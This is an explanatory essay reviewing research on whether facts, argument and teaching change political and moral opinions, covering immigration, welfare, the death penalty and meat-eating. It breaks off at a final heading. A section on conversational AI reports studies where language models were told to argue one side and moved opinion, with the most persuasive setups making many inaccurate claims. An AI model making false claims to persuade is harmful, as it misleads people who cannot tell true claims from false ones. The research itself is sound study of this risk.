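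On these figures, knowledge accounts for 0.046 of the 0.059 change, or nearly four-fifths. But this counts everything participants knew at the end as learned at the event, although they had answered 52.0 per cent of the questions correctly beforehand. If we count only the measured gain of 9.7 percentage points, knowledge accounts for about 0.007, or an eighth of the change. The same calculation gives between 16 and 19 per cent on the other three indices where knowledge mattered, and nothing on the social causes of crime.

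The lower figures leave out whatever people learned that wasn't on the quiz, which was probably a great deal. Both sets of figures also depend on the assumption that knowledge caused the differences between participants, and the results from Europolis and the 2004 online poll give reason to doubt it did. The facts in a typical quiz therefore probably explain only a small part of the change, perhaps less than a fifth.

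Information in a broader sense, including arguments and experts' answers, probably explains much more of the change. In New Haven, it is the most plausible cause of nearly all the change in opinion on revenue sharing. Opinions moved only after people had attended a session on the subject, and group pressure is usually weak at these events. Opinions changed less on familiar issues such as the airport, and the cause is less certain.

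Even the New Haven result is evidence of learning only if the experts and briefing materials were balanced, because a slanted panel would also have changed opinion just among the people who heard it.

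## What happens when people are simply told the facts?

At New Haven, researchers could not separate the effect of the facts from the effects of the arguments, experts and other participants. They can isolate the effect of facts with an *information experiment*, in which they give a random part of a survey sample only a short factual statement and compare that group's views on policy with everyone else's.

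Assigning people to groups at random prevents the confounding that affects simulations, and nobody has to volunteer for a weekend of discussion. Researchers also know exactly how much information they provided, since the only difference between the groups is a few sentences or numbers.

These experiments give people only a little information, and some people already know it. If 40 people in a group of 100 already know a fact, and learning it raises support for a policy by 10 points among the other 60, the experiment will show a rise of only 6 points. But some respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which would exaggerate the effect.

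### Crime, foreign aid and welfare

The political scientist Martin Gilens ran influential experiments for *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) in which he gave some Americans facts about crime and foreign aid. People who were told that the crime rate had been falling were less likely than the rest to want more money for prisons. People who were told that foreign aid takes less than one cent of every dollar the federal government spends were less likely to want it cut.

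These facts had the most effect on people who already scored high on general political knowledge. Gilens thinks such people find it easier to use a new fact in their political judgements. His result matters for simulations because the current opinions of people with top quiz scores don't reliably show what informed people think. Many of them don't know the facts about a particular policy and would change their minds if they learned them.

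A year earlier, Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues had much less success with facts about welfare (*Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, 2000). They telephoned 1,160 Illinois residents and told a random group of about 300 of them six facts, including what share of families were on welfare (7 per cent), how much a family received in a year (about $6,000) and how much of the federal budget went to welfare (1 per cent). A second group took a quiz on the same facts, and a control group was given neither the facts nor the quiz.

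On the quiz, 90 per cent of people chose the wrong figure for welfare's share of the budget, and only 3 per cent got more than half of the six answers right. Many were also confident in their answers. Among those who thought that 25 per cent of families were on welfare, 74 per cent felt confident, compared with 47 per cent of those who gave the right answer. Kuklinski and colleagues call people who are confident but wrong *misinformed* rather than uninformed, and expect them to resist correction. Most of the errors overstated the size or generosity of welfare, so they would not cancel out when researchers added up opinions.

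Yet the people who heard the six facts were no more favourable to welfare than the control group. One possible reason is that the corrections offset each other. People tended to overestimate how many families were on welfare and how much money those families received, but they underestimated how many mothers stayed on welfare for more than eight years. Correcting that last belief could make welfare less popular. Each of Gilens's facts, by contrast, was directly relevant to one spending decision.

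Kuklinski and colleagues then tried a blunter approach with students at Iowa State University. They asked each student what percentage of the budget went to welfare and what percentage should. The most common estimate was 16 per cent, and most students wanted the government to spend less than they had estimated but more than it actually spent. The researchers then told half of the students the true figure.

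Among students who did not hear the true figure, those who saw a large gap between actual and desirable spending favoured cuts much more strongly. Students who thought spending was 20 percentage points too high were about four points more in favour of cuts, on a nine-point scale, than those who thought it was 1 point too high. Among students who did hear the figure, the imagined gap no longer predicted their views, and as a group they supported welfare more. The main comparison used only 66 students, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in the wider public. But it suggests that people can use a fact when someone shows them exactly which of their reasons it contradicts.

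### Beliefs change more than preferences

Many later experiments measured both what people believed and what policies they wanted. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues showed Americans information online about income inequality and taxes. The information greatly changed people's views about inequality but only slightly changed what they wanted the government to do about it. The exception was the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances. Support for it doubled when people learned how few people leave enough to owe it.

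Americans in one survey guessed, on average, that 28 per cent of the population was born abroad, when the true figure was 12 per cent. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether telling people the true figure would make them more favourable to immigration. They left out Hispanic respondents and compared people who were told it with people who had only guessed. The table shows the difference between the two groups on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot).

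| Survey | Effect of hearing the true figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | +0.24 | More restrictive |
| 2008 | −0.29 | Less restrictive |
| 2010, first sample | +0.23 | More restrictive |
| 2010, second sample | +0.04 | No clear change |

The first three differences are all statistically significant, but they are not all in the same direction. A researcher with only the 2008 survey might have concluded that facts reduce hostility to immigration, and with only the 2006 survey, that they increase it. When Hopkins and colleagues combined the two samples from 2010, the effect was 0.10 and no longer significant. People who had most overestimated the number of immigrants, and so had the most to learn, did not respond more favourably than anyone else.

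Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) extended the work to seven experiments over 11 years, with the same general result. John Sides explains on the politics website Good Authority that people did accept the true figure for the immigrant share of the population. In one experiment, estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who read the figure and by 11 among those whose own guesses were explicitly corrected. But their attitudes to immigration did not change consistently.

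The largest count of such results concerns inequality. Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, reviewed 59 studies that gave people accurate information about subjects such as inequality, social mobility or their own place in the income distribution. Many of the studies tested several facts or asked about several policies, so there were 185 results. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, report that support for redistribution rose significantly in 23 per cent of these results, fell significantly in 14 per cent and did not change significantly in 63 per cent.

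People can accept the facts and still become less supportive of a policy. Someone who discovers that she is richer than she thought, for example, has a new reason to oppose higher taxes on people like her. Many experiments are too small to detect a modest effect, so a non-significant result doesn't mean that the facts had no effect. Pooled results are more useful. Across 35 experimental comparisons with 30,858 people, evidence that a policy works raised support for it by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. If the public starts evenly divided, that moves about 4 people in 100 from no to yes. An experiment with 500 people in each group would find an effect of that size statistically significant only about four times in ten.

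This average shift is less than a third of the one in Manchester, where participants became less punitive by 0.38 standard deviations after a weekend of discussion. It also comes from favourable conditions, since few facts are more relevant to a policy than whether it works. Effects can be harder to find in the field, where researchers who coordinated seven trials in six countries found no evidence overall that typical non-partisan information campaigns affected how people voted.

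Telling people that scientists agree can change their estimate of that agreement more than it changes their own beliefs. In 43 experiments, researchers told people about a scientific consensus on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccination. On average, these messages raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. The messages bear even less directly on views about what governments should do, which also depend on costs, fairness and trust.

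People tend to expect facts to have more effect than this. Blesse and colleagues asked about 3,000 Germans how information on inequality affects support for redistribution. On average, respondents put the chance that support would rise at 44 per cent, about twice the share in the review. Marino and colleagues asked 900 Americans which way opinion would move if people had more information. Liberals expected it to move to the left and conservatives to the right.

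### Why a new belief may leave a preference unchanged

Older research in psychology and political science held that facts had weak effects mainly because people were determined to protect what they already thought. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites newer work in which people usually move towards the evidence, even on contentious subjects. If people accept most facts, something else must often prevent the facts from changing what they want.

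One possibility is that the fact concerns a result that people give little weight when judging the policy. Suppose two rational voters learn that prison works less well than they thought, and each becomes 20 percentage points less confident that it reduces crime. One supports prison mainly to reduce crime and gives that result a weight of 10, so her support falls by 10 × 0.2, or 2. The other supports prison mainly because she thinks criminals deserve it and gives the reduction in crime a weight of 1, so her support falls by only 0.2.

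The number of immigrants may have little effect on people's attitudes. Sides suggests that people form their attitude to immigrants for other reasons and then give an estimate that fits it. If so, hostility causes the high estimates, and correcting them would not reduce it. Facts about what immigrants are like seem to matter more. In two online experiments, researchers gave half of the American participants five statistics about the size and characteristics of the immigrant population, and this improved attitudes to legal immigrants. Kustov and Landgrave (2023), in *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views*, argue that earlier corrections failed because they were not relevant. They told Americans how difficult it is to immigrate legally, and support for more open policies rose.

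An experiment by Blesse and colleagues on support for information campaigns provides an unusually clear case of a fact that was irrelevant to people's opinions. The researchers told some of their German respondents that 63 per cent of results showed no effect on support for redistribution. The share who thought "no effect" was the most common outcome rose from 46 to 63 per cent, and a difference remained in a follow-up a few days later. But support for government campaigns about inequality did not change. When asked why an informed public matters, about 40 per cent of respondents said that it was essential to democracy, a reason that does not depend on whether campaigns change opinions.

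When a fact removes one belief, another can also take its place. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and attitudes to immigration barely changed. The researchers attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts". For example, someone who objected to immigrants because of the cost of welfare might accept the correction and then object because of jobs. This is hard to distinguish from having had several reasons all along. Either way, one correction would do little, but a longer exchange that dealt with each reason in turn might do more.

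Distrust can keep a fact from changing people's views, either because they don't believe it or because they believe it but don't trust anyone to act on it. Kuziemko and colleagues found signs of the second problem, and attribute part of the weak effect on policy preferences to low trust in government. A person can be alarmed by inequality and still doubt that the government would spend a new tax well. If this explanation is right, her opinion might change a good deal if she also learned how well government programmes work, whichever way the evidence pointed.

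### Seeking information and reading citizens' summaries

In most information experiments, researchers choose the facts and respondents read them passively. In *Information Behavior and Political Preferences*, the political scientists Konstantin Vössing and Till Weber found that information has more effect on the preferences of people who actively seek it, probably because they can look for facts that bear on their own concerns. Someone who worries about wages can look up how immigration affects wages instead of reading how many immigrants there are. But people can also search for whatever supports the opinion they already hold, so actively seeking information doesn't guarantee a balanced view.

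Ordinary citizens can gather some of the facts for other voters. In 2009 Oregon set up the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a near-random panel of voters spends four or five days studying a proposal in an upcoming referendum. The panel hears supporters, opponents and neutral experts, then writes a one-page statement for the official voters' pamphlet. Several other states have tried the same procedure.

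*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 experiments on these statements, with 10,872 respondents. In the last month before a real vote, researchers randomly assigned voters to read the panel's statement, the official voter guide or nothing. Everybody then judged whether several claims about the proposal were true and said how confident they were. Each answer scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right).

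Voters who read the panel's statement scored modestly higher on knowledge. An earlier analysis of the experiments found that Democrats and Republicans gained equally. Ársælsson and Gastil found similar gains across many other groups, though ethnic minorities and people in some income brackets gained slightly less. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform a large public with little effort, because a few dozen people do the work and everyone else reads a page. But the 13 experiments measured knowledge, not support for the proposals, and raising knowledge is usually the easy step in information experiments.

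### Long conversations with AI systems

Conversations with AI systems have changed opinions much more than brief factual statements have. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

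In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points towards the model's position. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These are points on a 100-point scale of agreement, so a 10-point shift does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. On the 0-to-1 scale of the Manchester indices, the average shift would be 0.094, which is 1.5 times the largest change in those indices.

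The researchers also tested why the conversations worked by randomly assigning the models different strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Telling the models to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the arguments to the participant's background and opinions added less than half a point on average. Strategies that led models to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

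Participants received far more facts here than in the experiments where facts barely changed preferences, which may explain the apparent contradiction. In the most persuasive condition, each participant received about 22 factual claims, all supporting the same side and each presented as a reason for a particular conclusion. If one claim moves opinion by only 0.3 points, an experiment that supplies just one will usually fail to detect an effect. But the number of claims is not the only factor, since a 200-word message from the same models moved opinion only about two-thirds as much as a conversation.

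*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and three of them were about British political issues. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion on the 0-to-100 scale, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

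| Human persuaders | Shift towards the persuader's position | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Most of this effect had faded months later.

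The AI systems wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made an AI system write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. The restriction also made the replies shorter and slower to arrive, so the drop in claims may not explain the drop in persuasiveness. But persuasiveness was more closely related to the number of claims in a conversation than to the number of words.

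### Persuasion is not the same as becoming informed

If people changed their minds because they had learned many facts, these experiments might show what a better-informed public would think. One obstacle is that some of the claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But instructions and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

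Participants in the most persuasive conditions probably became both better informed and more misinformed. An average conversation contained 5.6 factual claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it contained 22.1, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate. Participants in those conditions therefore saw roughly 15 or 16 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

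False claims did not seem to work better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. An honest persuader could therefore do as well as a dishonest one by making as many claims. But participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion and with the feeling of having learned a lot, so that feeling is poor evidence that a person is better informed. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect it of lying or making things up.

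The other obstacle is that the models argued for one side, which would be a problem even if everything they said were accurate. The 2025 experiments used a politically balanced set of positions, and participants moved towards whichever position the researchers had assigned. Suppose a woman rates her support for a new tax at 50. After a model gives her 20 true facts for the tax, she might rate her support at 60, and after 20 true facts against it, she might rate it at 40. She would know more in either case, but her informed opinion can't be both 60 and 40. To estimate it, researchers would have to give her both sets of facts, as a Deliberative Poll tries to do, and then ask her to rate the tax again.

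## Do moral views change with information and argument?

Moral views often rest partly on facts. A woman who objects to factory farming because the animals suffer would lose that objection if she learned that they did not. But she might also think it wrong to kill animals for food however well they live, and no fact about farms contradicts that. Other moral views rest on feelings, such as disgust, that people may struggle to put into words. Information should therefore change some moral views a lot and others hardly at all.

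The death penalty is a useful test because people support it for both kinds of reason. In *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, Thomas describes two common beliefs behind that support. One is that executions deter potential murderers, which statistics could in principle refute. The other is that some crimes deserve death whether or not the punishment does any further good. This is a form of *retributivism*, the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it.

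### Justice Marshall's prediction

Justice Thurgood Marshall made the best-known prediction about informed moral opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. The American constitution forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments, and the Court interprets the phrase by society's evolving standards of decency, so public opinion has some legal weight. Marshall thought informed opinion was what mattered. He claimed that Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment and that, if fully informed, they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable".

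He had particular facts in mind, including that the death penalty costs more than life imprisonment, falls more heavily on poor people and minorities, and may kill innocent people. On deterrence, he relied on Thorsten Sellin, who had compared similar American states and found that those with the death penalty had about the same murder rates as those without it.

Marshall expected these facts to have little effect on people who supported the death penalty as retribution, but he set their views aside on legal grounds. If retribution alone could justify a punishment, he argued, any penalty a legislature chose would be acceptable, and the ban on cruel punishments would mean nothing. His argument may be good constitutional reasoning, but it doesn't help predict what an informed public would think, because that public would still include people who favor retribution.

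### Essays and courses on the death penalty

Sarat and Vidmar (1976), in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*, ran the first test of whether information changes people's views on the death penalty, with 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. Each person read one of four essays. One argued that executions do not deter crime, another covered discrimination, botched executions and the strain of years on death row, a third combined the two, and the control group's was about something else. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, report that support fell substantially after people read about the death penalty, but the facts did not lead a majority to oppose it. The session took an hour and left little time for reflection. Justice Marshall cited the study in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia*, the 1976 Supreme Court decision that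 allowed executions again.

Vidmar and a colleague, Tony Dittenhoffer, then tried a longer version with Canadian students. Participants read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, and discussed the subject in groups. Opposition rose from 33 to 71 per cent, as Marshall had predicted. But the study had only 39 participants, including a control group. If half of them were in the control group, the rise represents about eight people.

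*Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) followed 190 students at an Alabama university who took a course on the death penalty, and compared them with 82 students on other courses. The course took 40 hours over four weeks, nearly four times the hours of the Manchester sessions. It covered court rulings, deterrence, cost, unequal treatment, religion, retribution and wrongful convictions. Support for the death penalty fell modestly, and most students still favoured it at the end. Students chose their own courses, so those who studied the death penalty may have been unusually open to changing their minds.

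Later courses gave mixed results:

- Lee (2007), in *Death Penalty Knowledge, Opinion, And Revenge*, compared a death penalty class with another criminal justice class and found no sign that learning about the subject reduced support.
- *Can information change public opinion* describes a six-week course in which students who learned more tended to move in the direction Marshall had predicted.
- Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, surveyed 122 students before and after a semester's course. They found that greater knowledge went with greater opposition.

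Discussing the subject in class may itself have affected the results. In one of Bohm's other courses, students had to announce their position at the start of each session, and he concluded that views people state publicly are harder to change. The instructor's own position may also have influenced students. Harmon, who taught the 2022 course, tried not to reveal a position, but students can often guess it.

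### Why belief in retribution limits the change

Two studies, one by Sarat and Vidmar and one by Bohm and his colleagues, measured how strongly people believed in retribution. In both, support for the death penalty barely changed among strong believers and fell more among the rest. The simplest explanation is that most of the facts, such as those about deterrence, were irrelevant to the believers' reasons.

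But many people who mention deterrence may not rely on it either. In 1983 Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross published a survey of 500 people in northern California. Most said they would keep their view of the death penalty even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. People are not always good at predicting their own reactions, but the results from Lee's class also suggest this. Supporters there who cared little about retribution did not change their minds either, so retributivism cannot be the only obstacle.

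Clarke and colleagues argue that at least one kind of fact should matter to retributivists: how often courts convict innocent people. Someone who supports the death penalty because she thinks murderers deserve to die is relying on the courts to convict the right people. Clarke and colleagues cite estimates of one exoneration from death row for every five to seven executions. In their own small study, people who read about wrongful convictions reported weaker support for the death penalty, whatever their initial position, though few changed their views dramatically.

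Most supporters of the death penalty already accept the principle behind this argument. In a survey of 286 people in Arizona, 40 per cent supported the death penalty, but more than 90 per cent thought it wrong to execute a prisoner who might well be innocent, so at least three-quarters of the supporters must have thought so too. They could hold both views by believing that such cases are rare or that the courts will catch them. A high error rate would challenge that belief.

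However, knowing that mistakes happen is not enough to end support for the death penalty. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, 46 per cent of supporters already believed that innocent people had been executed. Studies have also produced different results on how much innocence matters. Harmon and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Lambert and Clarke, information about innocence significantly reduced support but information about deterrence did not. In Harmon and colleagues' own classes, knowledge about deterrence, cost and the race of victims predicted changes of opinion, but knowledge about innocence did not. One possible reason is that by 2022 most students had already heard of wrongful convictions.

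The modest effects of Bohm's courses also faded. Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, questioned former students and found that general support for the death penalty had returned to its original level within two to three years and was slightly higher after more than ten. The students' answers about personal involvement in the punishment did not change significantly at any point. Wider public opinion may partly explain the rebound, because national support rose to a peak of 80 per cent in 1994. Sandys found no rebound among 23 students about a year after a similar course.

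### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Courses on the death penalty mostly supply facts, while students in a philosophy class also have to assess an argument about what the facts imply. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether such a class changes what students think and what they buy for lunch.

In an experiment in four large classes at the University of California, Riverside, about half the discussion groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that factory farming causes great suffering and that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify it. These groups discussed the article for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video with footage from factory farms. The other groups studied the ethics of charitable giving and served as the control group for questions about meat.

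The three researchers disagreed about what would happen. Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for advocating vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it about as often.

About a week after the discussion, students answered an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) describes how they repeated the study in three classes in 2019. This time everyone in the classes studied meat, so the researchers compared each student's opinions with that student's earlier answers. They compared the classes' purchases with those of 226 students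 from outside the classes. The table shows the results from both studies and includes only purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks.

| Measure | 2017 classes | 2019 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 29% in the control group, 43% after studying meat | 37% before, 54% after |
| Agree that they should feel guilty about eating it | 25% in the control group, 37% after studying meat | 32% before, 42% after |
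| Purchases that contained meat, students who studied meat | 52% before, 45% after | 51% before, 42% after |
| Purchases that contained meat, comparison students | 52% before, 52% after | 52% before, 53% after |

Among students who studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell by about an eighth in the first study and a sixth in the second, contrary to what Schwitzgebel had expected. Almost nobody became a strict vegetarian, but many students seem to have bought meat somewhat less often.

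The first study was not fully randomised. In the spring classes the enrolment system sorted most students almost at random, but the researchers could not arrange this in the autumn. They gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only about a third redeemed it. Of those, 10 per cent in each group chose a vegetarian meal or item, so this measure showed no effect.

In 2017, all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and most students watched at least part of the video, so either could have explained the change in opinion. In 2019, most of the assistants ate meat, and only half the groups saw the video. Opinion changed at least as much in the groups that didn't see it. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 56 per cent in those groups, and from 35 to 51 per cent in the groups that did. There was also no detectable difference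 between students of vegetarian and non-vegetarian assistants. Meat purchases may have fallen further among students who saw the video, but the researchers had receipts for too few students to be sure.

Students' opinions and purchases were only loosely related. After the 2019 classes, students who considered factory-farmed meat unethical bought meat in 20 per cent of their purchases, compared with 26 per cent for other students. The class may have led some students to act on a view they already held, without changing that view.

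Economists found a similar but smaller effect at Occidental College. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise it, students in five of ten economics classes spent about 55 minutes learning how meat production affects the climate and how a vegetarian diet affects health. The share of their meals that contained meat fell from 58 to 54 per cent, then returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year. In the control group it stayed between 65 and 67 per cent. That group had bought more meat from the start, which is unsurprising when researchers assign only ten classes.

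In the Riverside classes, the assigned reading argued only against eating meat, and students heard the other side only from the assistants and one another. The researchers describe this as normal in philosophy teaching, especially when most students are likely to oppose the reading's position. But the results show how students respond to a case against eating meat, and a course with readings on both sides might have changed fewer minds.

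### Arguments for giving to charity

The students who discussed charity in 2017 read an article in which Singer says that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when the same money could save a life. Afterwards they were no more likely than the students who had studied meat to call luxury spending unethical. They were less inclined to avoid it, averaging −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04 for the meat group.

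Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may have resented the challenge, or may have realised for the first time how much they would have to give up. Singer, for example, counts spending $200 a month in restaurants as a luxury. If the second explanation is right, the students liked the principle less because they better understood what it demands.

Lindauer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*, had more success with a related argument. People who read a version of Singer's argument, which compares ignoring distant poverty to letting a child drown in a shallow pond, gave more to charity than a control group did. The argument worked about as well as a picture of a child in need. This greater success may be because making a single donation is much less demanding than promising to give up luxuries.

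Evidence from ordinary ethics courses is weaker. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. He found no overall effect on behaviour, but thought the research too limited to support a conclusion.

### Reasons and counterexamples

In experiments with invented dilemmas, everyone starts with the same facts, so researchers can isolate the effect of moral reasons. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a dilemma, showed them reasons for one option or both, and let them choose again. People were slightly more likely to switch after reading reasons against their first choice than after reading reasons for it. But most kept their first choice whichever reasons they read, and they rated reasons supporting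 it more highly.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tried to change people's belief in a general principle instead. Their participants strongly agreed that one should do whatever saves the most lives. They then considered a case in which almost everyone thought it would be wrong to follow that principle. A well-known example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. Participants' belief in the principle fell and was still lower several hours later.

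The two results are compatible. Stanley and colleagues gave people reasons to abandon a judgement they had just made, whereas a counterexample shows people that their judgement conflicts with a principle, and they can keep the judgement by giving up the principle. People seem more willing to do that than to give up the judgement, at least when the principle is abstract and they have never had to apply it.

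Moral judgements may be easier to influence before people have made up their minds. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, gave Americans an early chatbot's advice either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Participants' judgements tended to follow the advice they read, and they underestimated its influence on them. Like one-sided political conversations, such advice can move people in either direction, so its effect is not evidence of which view they would hold if they knew more.

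### Do values change, or only how people apply them?

Opinions about meat changed as much as many opinions on policy. They shifted by 0.35 standard deviations in the first study and 0.43 in the second, compared with 0.38 for punishment in Manchester and an average of 0.11 when researchers only tell people whether a policy works. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts in both meat studies would be about 0.10, close to the average effect of a political conversation with an AI system.

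However, the researchers chose meat partly because they thought students' opinions on it were unstable, which made it a favourable case for finding change. Opinion on the death penalty changed only modestly after 40 hours of teaching in Alabama, and average support for it in Manchester hardly changed. It therefore seems to matter less whether an issue is moral than whether people have settled views on it and whether the new information bears on their reasons.

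Most of these changes do not require new values. Rachels appeals to the idea that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a minor pleasure, which most students probably accepted before they read him. They could change their minds about meat by learning how farms treat animals, or by noticing for the first time that the idea applies to what they eat. Similarly, a retributivist who turns against the death penalty because courts convict innocent people still believes that the guilty deserve punishment. Lee tested this more directly and found that learning about the death penalty did not make students more or less retributive.

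Horne and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a principle can change, but even their participants lost some of their belief in the principle because it clashed with another moral judgement they already held. Values may also have changed in the meat studies without the researchers noticing, because the researchers asked whether eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, but not how much animal suffering mattered compared with other things. A student who came to care more about animals would have given the same answers as one who had only learned more about farms.

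Nearly all the evidence on the death penalty and meat comes from North American students, many of them on courses they had chosen. Among people who received information, the main exception is the residents of Amherst, who had only an hour. Students may change their minds more easily than older people, or may be more willing to give the answers they think a teacher wants. Most of the teaching on meat and many of the death penalty essays also favoured one side, and when opinion moved, it was usually towards that side. These studies are therefore better evidence on whether moral views can change than on where balanced information would lead them.

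## Does more information bring views together or drive them apart?

Balanced information includes points that support each side, so its effect on people who start out disagreeing is hard to predict. It might bring their views closer together, shift them all in the same direction or drive them further apart.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to know a group's informed opinion. Suppose supporters of a policy average 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and opponents average 30. If both groups move to about 50 as they learn more, the public is close to having a single informed opinion. If they move to 90 and 10, the average is still 50, but almost nobody holds that view and the two sides are further apart than before. Simulations allow for either result, since informed women and men may differ more than less informed ones do.

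### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The classic evidence that information drives people apart comes from an experiment psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students also read criticisms of each study and replies to them.

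Supporters of the death penalty thought the first study was better conducted, and opponents thought the second was. Lord and colleagues called this *biased assimilation*. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters reported that their views had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

Motivated reasoning could explain this. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished *accuracy goals*, which lead people to look for the right answer, from *directional goals*, which lead them to look for the answer they want. People with strong directional goals search for flaws in unwelcome evidence and accept welcome evidence without much thought. Taber and Lodge brought the theory into political science in 2006. They gave students at Stony Brook University arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and many reported stronger opinions afterwards.

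The 1979 experiment had no control group, so nobody could tell what the students would have reported after reading something else. Guess and Coppock repeated it with nearly 700 Americans in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), randomly varying which two studies each person read. The 118 people who read one study on each side answered much as the Stanford students had. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points further in favour, and opponents 3.1 points further against.

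People randomly assigned to read one study on each side believed slightly more in deterrence than people assigned to read two inconclusive studies. The difference was 0.28 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, but only the difference among opponents was statistically significant. The mixed evidence therefore seems to have moved supporters and opponents in the same direction, although they reported moving in opposite directions.

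People's reports of their own change may be unreliable, because someone who has just argued against an unwelcome study can feel more certain without their opinion having changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarisation in such reports, but Guess and Coppock know of no replication that found it by comparing opinions before and after people saw the evidence. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence polarises some people, but infrequently.

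Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on the minimum wage and on gun control, the latter shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Across all three subjects, they estimated 24 effects on groups of people with different starting views. Twenty-three were in the direction of the information, and 11 of those were statistically significant. Views on gun control barely moved. These effects are group averages, so a few people could still have moved against the information.

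### Corrections that backfire

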